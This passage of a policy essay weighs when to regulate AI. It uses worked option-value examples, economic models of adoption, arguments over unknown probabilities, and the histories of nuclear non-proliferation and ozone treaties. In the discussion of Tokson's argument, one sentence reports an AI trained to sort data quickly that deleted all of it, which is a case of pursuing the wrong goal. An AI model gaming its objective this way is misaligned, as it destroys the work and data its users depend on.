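In this illustration, which uses invented figures, an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100. A rule that costs 6 would prevent all of the harm if the government adopted it now. If the government waits, it will learn for certain whether the danger is real, but a late rule will prevent only a share s of the harm.

Acting now costs 6 whatever happens. If the government waits, there is a 90% chance that it learns there is no danger and pays nothing. There is a 10% chance that it has to pay 6 for the rule and also suffers the part of the harm that the late rule fails to prevent. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

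0.1 × [6 + 100 × (1 − s)] = 0.6 + 10 × (1 − s)

This is less than 6 when s is more than 0.46, so waiting is better if a late rule would still prevent more than 46% of the harm. How much it would prevent depends on how the response time compares with the warning time.

Now suppose a late rule would prevent only 30% of the harm. Waiting then costs 7.6, so acting now is better. But the government may be able to prepare, for example by hiring experts in advance. If preparation costs 0.5 and raises the share of harm prevented from 30% to 80%, the expected cost falls to 0.5 + 0.6 + 2 = 3.1. This is about half the cost of acting now and well under half the cost of waiting unprepared.

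| Policy | Expected cost if the harm has a 1% probability | 10% probability | 30% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Adopt the rule now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait unprepared (s = 0.3) | 0.76 | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Prepare, then wait (s = 0.8) | 0.76 | 3.1 | 8.3 |

At a probability of 1%, waiting is far better than acting now, even for an unprepared government. Preparing first saves exactly what it costs, so it is no better than waiting unprepared. At 30%, the government should act now, because even a prepared government would lose too much while it waited. With these figures, preparing and then waiting is the best of the four policies for any probability between 1% and about 21%.

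The example treats the whole cost of an early rule as unavoidable. Suppose instead that only 2 of the 6 is incurred before we learn whether the danger is real, and that the government reliably repeals the rule if it isn't. If the probability that the danger is real is 10%, acting now has an expected cost of 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4, which is less than the 3.1 for preparing and waiting. The case for early rules is therefore much stronger if legislatures repeal rules they no longer need.

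### Evidence that can be wrong

Governments can rarely be certain whether a danger is real. Suppose a danger has a 10% probability of being real, and the evidence raises an alarm in 80% of cases where it is real and 20% of cases where it isn't. In 100 such cases, a government would expect 8 true alarms, 18 false alarms and 2 real dangers that raise no alarm.

A government that prepares, waits and adopts the rule after an alarm now has an expected cost of 5.66, only slightly less than the 6 for acting at once. Waiting loses most of its advantage because the government sometimes misses the danger and sometimes adopts a rule it doesn't need. Perfect evidence would bring the expected cost back down to 3.1, so the government could spend up to about 2.5 on testing that provided it and still be better off.

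The standard of proof also matters. Even after an alarm, the danger is only about 31% likely, so a government that refused to act until the danger was more likely than not would ignore every alarm and waste its preparation. With these costs, it should adopt the rule after an alarm, because the rule would prevent about 25 of expected harm and cost 6.

At a starting probability of 1%, false alarms outnumber true ones by about 25 to 1, so the danger is only about 4% likely even after an alarm. A late rule would prevent about 3 of expected harm and cost 6, so the government should ask for stronger evidence before adopting it. The same alarm can therefore justify action by one official and not by another if they started with different estimates of the danger.

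### Acemoglu and Lensman on the pace of adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may cause a disaster. In their model, every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to the new one. If the disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back.

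Society doesn't know at first whether a disaster will ever happen, but each year without one makes it more confident that none will. In the main numerical example, the probability that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

In the version they used for this example, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

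N − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N ÷ (ρ − G)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the sector's yearly gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the value today of everything the sector would lose if it couldn't switch back. The yearly harm is δ times the sector's output, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

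At the start, μλη is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. Even this small rate matters because a trapped sector would suffer harm forever. Society should therefore begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and move on to the others as it becomes more confident. The best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

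Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes a possible disaster worse. Second, faster growth makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less.

Their numbers make this effect especially strong. At their discount rate of 4% a year, a permanent loss that grows along with the technology has a present value of about 71 times its first-year size if growth is 2.6%, but 500 times if growth is 3.8%. The result of almost 60 years thus comes from a growth rate very close to the discount rate. It also requires the harm in each sector to be larger than what the sector produces with the technology. If the harm is smaller, faster growth calls for faster, though still gradual, adoption.

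In this model, society can only wait if companies hold back. Companies bear only part of the harm they cause, so without rules they adopt the technology too early. The option value of waiting is therefore a reason for early rules that slow adoption, rather than for leaving companies alone. These rules could be a tax on using the technology that varies by sector, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely while the riskiest ones have to wait until a set date.

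Regulators would need to know roughly which sectors could cause the most harm, and people who raise the hypotheticals objection doubt that regulators know this. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume some such knowledge, and point to the list of high-risk uses in the European Union's AI Act. They also urge caution about their conclusions because the true values are very uncertain. They add that fast adoption might be best after all if regulation could prevent misuse.

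The model covers the spread of AI through the economy but mostly leaves out the training of more dangerous systems in laboratories. A rule that kept AI out of schools and hospitals for ten years would not protect anyone from an AI system that caused harm while running on its developer's own computers.

### Gans on learning through use

The case for slow adoption also depends on where information comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger just as fast whether nobody uses the technology or everybody does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning" and noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed it too. That assumption makes sense for a wilderness, because people can find out how much they value a valley without flooding it. But people may have to use an AI system to discover what it does to them.

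Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, replaced this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The paper's model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes it more likely that any harm will be discovered before the second. If harm is discovered and adoption is reversible, the government stops the use of the technology.

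Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 5. Someone who ignored learning would adopt it only if the probability of harm was below 20%. If the probability is 30%, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. But adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, so in the second period there is a 70% chance of getting the benefit safely, which is worth 0.7. The total is +0.2. In this example, learning justifies the expected loss in the first period for probabilities of harm up to 33%.

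The advice changes if nobody can undo the adoption. With the same figures and a 15% probability of harm, someone who ignored the chance to learn would adopt AI everywhere at once, while someone who expected to learn would stop at about 71% of full adoption in the first period, to limit the damage if the news was bad. If the probability of harm is 21%, expecting to learn leads to more adoption instead of less. Someone who ignored learning would not adopt AI at all, while someone who expected to learn would try it at about 47% of full scale.

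Gans compares each case with one in which nobody learns anything. An optimist here is someone who, before learning more, expects the benefits of AI to exceed its harms.

| How society learns | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through real use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| Through laboratory tests or the passage of time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

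He accepts that laboratory tests work well for some products, such as drugs, but they are less useful when the effects depend on how people respond. Generative AI might discourage students from working by making them harder to assess, but over time it might also give them new ways to learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, also lists misinformation and the replacement of workers as harms that people can hardly judge until AI is in real use. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends running small experiments while the damage can still be limited, instead of pausing.

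This is a strong argument for trying out AI tutors in a few hundred schools. It is much weaker when the possible harm is a catastrophe, because the first clear signal might be the catastrophe itself. Gans was mainly concerned with harms like those of earlier information technology, and his model assumes that the government can stop a reversible harm almost as soon as it learns of it. If the government took three years to respond, the harm would continue for those three years, and learning through use would be less attractive.

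Developers can also learn about some dangerous capabilities before the public uses a model. They can measure how well it breaks into test computers before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This is close to the laboratory learning in the lower row of the table. But they have to build a model before they can test it, so even laboratory learning about the next generation of AI involves some risk from theft or accident.

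In a later working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans found that after-the-fact measures, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. Liability lets companies and governments gather information before anyone imposes limits. Like existing law, it still requires a culprit who can pay. In his earlier paper, he also suggested spending in advance to limit harm, which he described as a form of insurance. The money could go to social security and education for people whose jobs AI replaces, tools against misinformation, and cyber-security.

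### When nobody knows the probability

The reasoning so far has relied on at least a rough probability. Some critics of regulation argue that no reliable estimate exists for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor took this view in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, and held that the state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered them on the legal website Lawfare. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argued that their principle would invalidate much of existing law, and that governments already regulate dangers they can't measure precisely, including climate change and pandemics. When a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.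 He thought maximin supported meaningful regulation of AI, and called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

Tokson also argued that the probability is not completely unknown. He suggested breaking the danger into steps, using precedents to estimate the probability of each, and multiplying the results. AI already beats the best human players at chess and Go, which is some evidence about whether it could surpass people more generally. Some systems have pursued the wrong goal, such as one trained to sort data quickly that deleted all of it because that was quickest. And people have driven many less capable species to extinction.

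However, small disagreements about each step become large when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose one person gives the three steps probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. Another person doubles each probability and gets 8%. In the worked example, the first person would see no gain from preparation, while the second would think it reduces the expected loss from waiting from about 6.1 to 2.6. Precedents can show that a danger isn't absurd, but they don't bring the estimates close together.

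Maximin avoids the need for a probability estimate, but it can require regulation even when the harm is extremely unlikely. In the worked example, the worst result of acting now is a cost of 6, compared with 26.5 for a prepared government that waits and 76 for an unprepared one. Under maximin, the government should therefore adopt the rule now, even if the harm had a probability of one in a million. Tokson's word "nontrivial" rules out such cases, but applying it requires a judgment about probability. Like the strong precautionary principle, maximin also gives no clear answer if regulation could itself lead to a catastrophe.

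Broughel, on the other side, warns against "Pascal's mugging", a name from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's story, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back an enormous reward the next day. Pascal hardly believes him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. In the same way, someone who counts human extinction as an almost unlimited loss can justify any expense to make it very slightly less likely.

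Broughel would rely less on such calculations and demand evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution works. In his Competitive Enterprise Institute paper, he recommends dealing with most AI risks only after problems emerge. He concedes that this may not work for existential risks, though he presumes that there would be early signs. He also accepts strict precaution against harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he thinks it reasonable for the law to restrict access to an AI program that would probably give people an easy way to make dangerous pathogens.

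The charge of Pascal's mugging is fair against anyone who makes up for a lack of evidence by imagining a larger disaster, but not against every argument about unlikely harms. Households reasonably insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year. An unknown probability is also not necessarily a tiny one, so claiming that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe is no reason to treat it as one in a million.

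Broughel's demand for evidence is reasonable if evidence includes tests of what a model can do, but not if it means an observed catastrophe. A government can also work out the range of probabilities over which each measure would be worthwhile, instead of choosing a single figure. In the worked example, an official who puts the probability of danger at 2% and another who puts it at 20% would both prepare and then wait. Their agreement depends on how much the preparation achieves. If it raised the share of harm that a late rule prevents from 30% to only 35%, the official with the 20% estimate would want the rule at once, and the one with the 2% estimate would wait without preparing.

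## Nuclear weapons: from the first test to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Writers on AI governance often use nuclear weapons as an example of how long it takes to make a rule. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which countries without such weapons promise not to acquire them, entered into force almost 25 years later. For most of those years nobody was negotiating the treaty, and it entered into force less than five years after the first drafts.

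### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came before anyone had tested one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling atomic energy, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Neither leader did so. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

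After the war, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, wrote a plan in only ten weeks. It began work on 7 January 1946 and delivered its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) on 17 March. Its advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work itself, while countries ran power plants on fuel it supplied. The authority would spread its own plants around the world so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

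Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chief negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, eleven months after the first test. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States could have kept making bombs through most of the process.

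Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban nuclear weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and leave enforcement until afterwards. When the commission voted on 31 December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. In *Negotiating International Control*, the U.S. Department of Energy calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

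Zaidi and Dafoe describe the failure as "overdetermined", because many things worked against agreement. Any sequence of steps toward a deal would have exposed one side first. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb the Soviet program. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep theirs as a counterweight to the Soviet army, and they expected to stay ahead for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test.

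The plan also rested on two technical mistakes. Its designers believed that nuclear fuel could be treated so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe note is impossible. They also thought uranium was rare. By the 1950s, prospectors had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales 2026), a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory. If the authority had been created, its members would have had to redesign it within about ten years. The plan's designers were some of the best-informed people in the world, and they made these mistakes after the bomb had destroyed two cities. Like the home-taping law of 1992, the plan shows that rules can rest on poor foresight even after the technology exists.

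### Where to start the clock

In December 1953 President Eisenhower made a less ambitious proposal, Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civil nuclear technology with countries that promised not to make weapons. This led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded on 29 July 1957. The IAEA mainly checked how countries used nuclear material, whereas the authority that Oppenheimer's group had wanted would have owned the world's supply.

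Ireland made the spread of nuclear weapons a separate diplomatic issue. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, introduced a draft resolution at the United Nations on 17 October 1958 and raised the issue again every year. The General Assembly adopted Irish resolutions in 1959, 1960 and 1961, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. The last passed unanimously on 4 December 1961 and called for negotiations on a treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

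The United States submitted a draft treaty on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union submitted a rival one on 24 September. On 24 August 1967 they put forward matching texts. Governments signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970 (U.S. State Department, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*), once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other signatories had ratified it.

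| Starting point | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| First test, July 1945 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| First Soviet test, August 1949 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| IAEA founded, July 1957 | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| First Irish draft, October 1958 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Unanimous UN resolution, December 1961 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| First US draft, August 1965 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
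| Matching US and Soviet texts, August 1967 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The world had nuclear weapons for 25 years without this treaty, and negotiating and ratifying a text took four and a half years after one superpower had decided what it wanted. People can therefore quote the top row to show that treaties are slow, or the bottom half to show that governments act once they have a clear problem.

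Response time starts when evidence persuades governments, so the right row depends on what they had to be persuaded of. Hiroshima convinced them that the bomb was dangerous. The NPT deals with the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and it leaves the original danger in place by letting five countries keep their weapons. Governments in general first showed that they wanted a treaty against this spread in the 1961 vote, which gives a response time of about eight years. However, voting for a resolution commits a government to little, even when the vote is unanimous, and a sceptic could reasonably say that the superpowers were not persuaded until 1965.

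A government that starts from nothing would need more than four and a half years. Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties for *Evolution of Treaties*. Most of the treaties had been in preparation for years or decades before a political opening allowed formal talks to begin. Diplomats working on the nuclear treaty in 1965 could draw on seven years of Irish resolutions and an inspection agency that already had staff.

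### When did the treaty start to work?

A response is complete only when officials apply the rule, and the treaty needed more work after March 1970. It requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, known as safeguards, but leaves the details to separate agreements with the IAEA. The agency's members settled the standard terms for "comprehensive safeguards" in the early 1970s. Under these terms, a country declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check its accounts against their own measurements. Cameras and seals help them notice if someone moves material between visits.

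This works well for material that a country has declared. But Iraq, a party to the treaty, ran a secret weapons program that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some where a country has declared no nuclear material. Each country decides whether to accept it. Inspectors therefore got this tool for finding hidden work 27 years after the treaty took effect and 52 years after the first test.

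Counting all of this as response time would be misleading, since the earlier inspections already did some good. But a comparison with AI should include some of the time after a treaty is signed, because a treaty on frontier AI would need inspectors and ways to check compliance, and the first version of those methods would probably miss something.

### Who acquired the bomb in the meantime

Four more countries tested a nuclear bomb after the United States and before the treaty entered into force: the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. The French and Chinese tests came after Ireland's first draft, and China's came almost three years after the unanimous resolution.

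The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so all five countries that had tested one by then qualified. With a cut-off date in 1958, only three would have. India first tested a device in 1974, too late to qualify, and has never joined the treaty. Neither has Pakistan, which has since tested weapons, nor Israel, which most governments believe has them. Besides postponing the rule, the delay gave a permanent legal privilege to countries that already had the technology, and other countries have resented that privilege ever since.

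Nuclear stockpiles grew faster than the number of countries that had them. Zaidi and Dafoe give fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The treaty sets no limit on stockpiles and only commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

### What took the time

Superpower rivalry accounts for most of the gap between 1946 and the early 1960s. In a 2025 review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, Hatz reports one explanation of why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear powers small. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve that monopoly. If this is right, much of the delay came from waiting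 for the balance of power to change, and diplomats could not have shortened it by starting earlier.

Alliances caused the next delay. The United States began stationing nuclear bombs in Europe in 1954 (PIR Center, *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*). It later proposed a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries, and the Soviet Union feared that West Germany would gain a share in controlling the weapons. The American and Soviet drafts of 1965 were far apart on this point, but between the autumn of 1966 and the summer of 1967 the two sides agreed on wording that forbids nuclear powers from handing over weapons or control of them. The Americans held that bombs on allied soil could stay as long as Americans controlled them. The allies wanted to be sure of this, and Alberque's (2017) history of NATO and the treaty lists the questions they asked about the draft.

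When the superpowers presented their matching drafts in August 1967, they left the article on inspections blank because the issue was still unsettled. Several West European countries already had a common inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want the IAEA to replace it. Countries without the bomb also disliked submitting their nuclear power industries to foreign inspectors when nuclear-armed countries did not have to.

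The last problem was what these countries would get in return. American memoranda published by the National Security Archive describe their "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The final text therefore recognizes a right to civil nuclear technology and includes the promise to negotiate on disarmament. It also limited the treaty to an initial term of 25 years, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995.

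According to *Treaty on the non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an account in the UN's disarmament yearbook, growing cooperation on civil nuclear energy in the mid-1950s made the spread of weapons a more urgent problem. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost 60 countries received research reactors that ran on weapon-grade uranium. Many more governments and industries therefore had a stake in the rules than in 1946, when only the United States had working plants of any size. This part of the history fits Collingridge's point that a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads.

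### Does the case favour waiting?

People who object to regulating hypotheticals can argue that governments regulated nuclear weapons after two had been used in war, when they were no longer hypothetical. The plan that came closest to anticipating the future relied on false beliefs about uranium. The treaty that lasted came late and dealt with a problem diplomats understood.

But that problem was still mostly in the future. In March 1963, when only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, expected as many as eight new nuclear powers by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany have never built a bomb, and South Africa built a few and then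 dismantled them. The NPT was a preemptive rule in the sense that governments adopted it on the strength of forecasts, before the harm had happened.

The forecasts turned out too high, but nobody knows how much of that is due to the treaty. American security guarantees also made a national bomb less attractive to Germany and Japan, and weapons programs were expensive. A successful AI treaty would leave the same uncertainty, because critics could say that the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would never have happened anyway.

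### Does it favour an early start?

The Baruch Plan is a difficult case for the lead-time argument because it shows that starting early is not enough when the main rivals prefer to compete. American officials began early, had a detailed text within eight months of the first test and put a plan to the United Nations three months later. It had no effect on the American or Soviet weapons programs. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking in Washington would have saved it, and they name only large changes that might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or an equal balance of forces between the two countries.

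Even so, the dates support the main concern behind the lead-time argument. If the goal was to prevent a second country from getting the bomb, governments had about four years after Hiroshima. The NPT took four and a half years by the shortest count that includes drafting. A government that waited for the Soviet test before starting would have been trying to control an arms race that was already under way.

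Some of the early work also proved useful later, because the IAEA had existed for more than twelve years when the NPT required inspections. Building a body with technical staff before agreeing on what it should enforce resembles the policy of preparing and then waiting. But as a side effect of this preparation, Atoms for Peace spread knowledge and equipment along with the inspections. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received civil help and later built weapons.

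Some people in these years also made a lead-time argument for preventive war. Someone who heard the philosopher Bertrand Russell speak in the late 1940s recalled him saying that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, since afterwards it would be too late. Several American generals and journalists also favored a preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens. The reasoning about time was sound, because the chance to act was about to disappear, but it did not show whether attacking was worth the harm it would cause.

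### What an earlier treaty could have prevented

A treaty binds only the countries that join it. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, so a similar treaty in 1958 would probably not have stopped their tests. It might have recognized only three nuclear powers and put legal pressure on France and China, but that is a much smaller gain than the table of years suggests.

Earlier rules on civil exports look more promising. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s on a promise of peaceful use, without international inspections. If suppliers had insisted on inspections from the beginning, India would have had to break an agreement openly or build a reactor on its own. Only a few exporting countries would have had to agree to this.

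The largest possible gain from earlier regulation was a limit on the number of weapons. An agreement in 1949 to stop at a few hundred bombs would have prevented most of the later build-up, but neither superpower showed interest in one. An estimate of the harm from delay should therefore count only the agreements governments might have accepted at the time.

### Uranium, chips and software

Nuclear safeguards rely on a physical substance that inspectors can find and measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that AI chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable, made by a small number of suppliers, and used for both civil and military purposes. But chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them, which is impossible with plutonium.

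Inspectors at a nuclear plant can also tell roughly what it is for, because reactor fuel is usually less enriched than the uranium in bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a data center would give them no physical trace of which computations its operators had run. Looking inside the model would not settle the matter yet, because methods for interpreting neural networks do not produce evidence that experts would generally accept, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

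Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers. They argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old weapon changes that country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees. The NPT could therefore sort countries by whether they had exploded a device before a certain date, and an explosion is hard to hide or dispute. Negotiators on AI would have to choose a level of capability or computing power, and developers might pass it without anyone outside noticing.

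The uranium mistake is also a warning for anyone who wants to control AI through chips. Chip controls would weaken in a similar way if more companies learned to make advanced chips, or if developers found ways to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

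## Ozone: from the first warning to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer lies roughly 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies once put in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited these gases, and its members later ended almost all their production. People can cite the protocol, like the nuclear treaty, as evidence that governments act either slowly or quickly.

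### A harm nobody had seen

In the early 1930s, the American chemical company DuPont launched CFCs under the name Freon, replacing refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive and sometimes deadly. By 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC-powered spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. James Lovelock, a British scientist who had measured CFCs in the air, wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". He later found he had been completely wrong, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*.

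The first warning came on 28 June 1974, in a paper in *Nature* by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. They reasoned that CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and that rain does not wash them out. The gases therefore drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees atoms of chlorine (Cl), which set off two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns ozone (O₃) into ordinary oxygen (O₂). The second frees the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

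Molina and Rowland calculated that the two main CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. If companies kept releasing them at the same rate, their concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times the level of the early 1970s. CFCs were already in use, and the two chemists had described how they could destroy ozone, but the harm was still hypothetical because they had no measurements showing that any ozone had disappeared.

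The hypotheticals objection fits the early part of this history well. No legislature in 1931 could have foreseen what CFCs would do to the upper atmosphere, and a ban on unproven refrigerants would have kept the poisonous ones in kitchens. After 1974 the objection is weaker, because governments had a specific forecast that scientists could test.

### From the forecast to the treaty

In March 1978, less than four years after the paper, US federal agencies banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or other gases, so the ban cost them little. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar rules. But companies went on using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and solvents.

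At first, other governments agreed only to study the problem. In 1977 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for research and monitoring, according to its Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*. Anyone waiting for better evidence would then have seen the danger apparently shrink, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone from about 16.5% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

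Treaty talks began in 1982, and each bloc proposed the kind of rule it already had. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a ban on CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 contained no limits. It committed countries to sharing information, and a resolution adopted with it allowed UNEP to start negotiating a protocol, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains.

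Less than two months later, on 16 May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that large amounts of ozone were disappearing over Antarctica every spring. People soon called this the ozone hole. Formal talks on limits opened in December 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

The NUS Centre for International Law notes that the negotiators wrote the starting date, 1 January 1989, into the treaty. To take effect then, the treaty had to be ratified by at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and enough ratified in time. The Ozone Secretariat dates the first limits to 1988, but under the treaty text, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they apply only from the seventh month after entry into force, which was July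 1989.

| Starting point | Years to signature | Years to entry into force | Years to first limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 15.0 |
| US ban on most CFC spray cans, March 1978 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Ozone-hole paper, May 1985 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Formal talks on limits, December 1986 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

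The Montreal Protocol became binding 14.5 years after the first paper, a figure that people who think treaties are slow can cite. People who think governments act quickly once they see clear evidence can cite the two years and four months between the ozone-hole paper and the signing, but the signing did not yet require any country to act. The first compulsory cut came in July 1993, over eight years after the ozone-hole paper.

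The ozone hole is a doubtful starting point for measuring response time, because it may not be what persuaded governments. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks relied on forecasts of worldwide ozone loss and never discussed Antarctica. The hole did alarm the public, which probably made agreement easier. Measured from the opening of formal talks, the response took about two and a half years, but diplomats had already spent three years on the Vienna Convention. As with nuclear inspections, the response was fast partly because governments had done some of the work earlier.

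### What scientists knew in September 1987

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs. Others thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and still others thought solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone.

The 1974 theory identified the right gases but did not predict the ozone hole. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and they wrote that essentially nothing was known about reactions between chlorine and particles in the upper atmosphere. Those reactions turned out to be crucial to the most dramatic damage. In the extreme cold over Antarctica, clouds form high in the atmosphere, and their particles help chlorine destroy ozone, as NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, explains.

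In the month of the signing, scientists were flying research aircraft into the hole. They found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose. They released their first results on 30 September, two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists organised by NASA, concluded that chlorine from human activity was mainly responsible for the hole, and found that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes.

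By 1987, most scientists accepted the basic chlorine chemistry, but they disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole and about how much ozone the rest of the world would lose. *Montreal Protocol*, an encyclopedia entry, stresses that governments moved from calling for research to calling for precautionary rules "even in the face of continuing uncertainty". The treaty's preamble refers to "precautionary measures".

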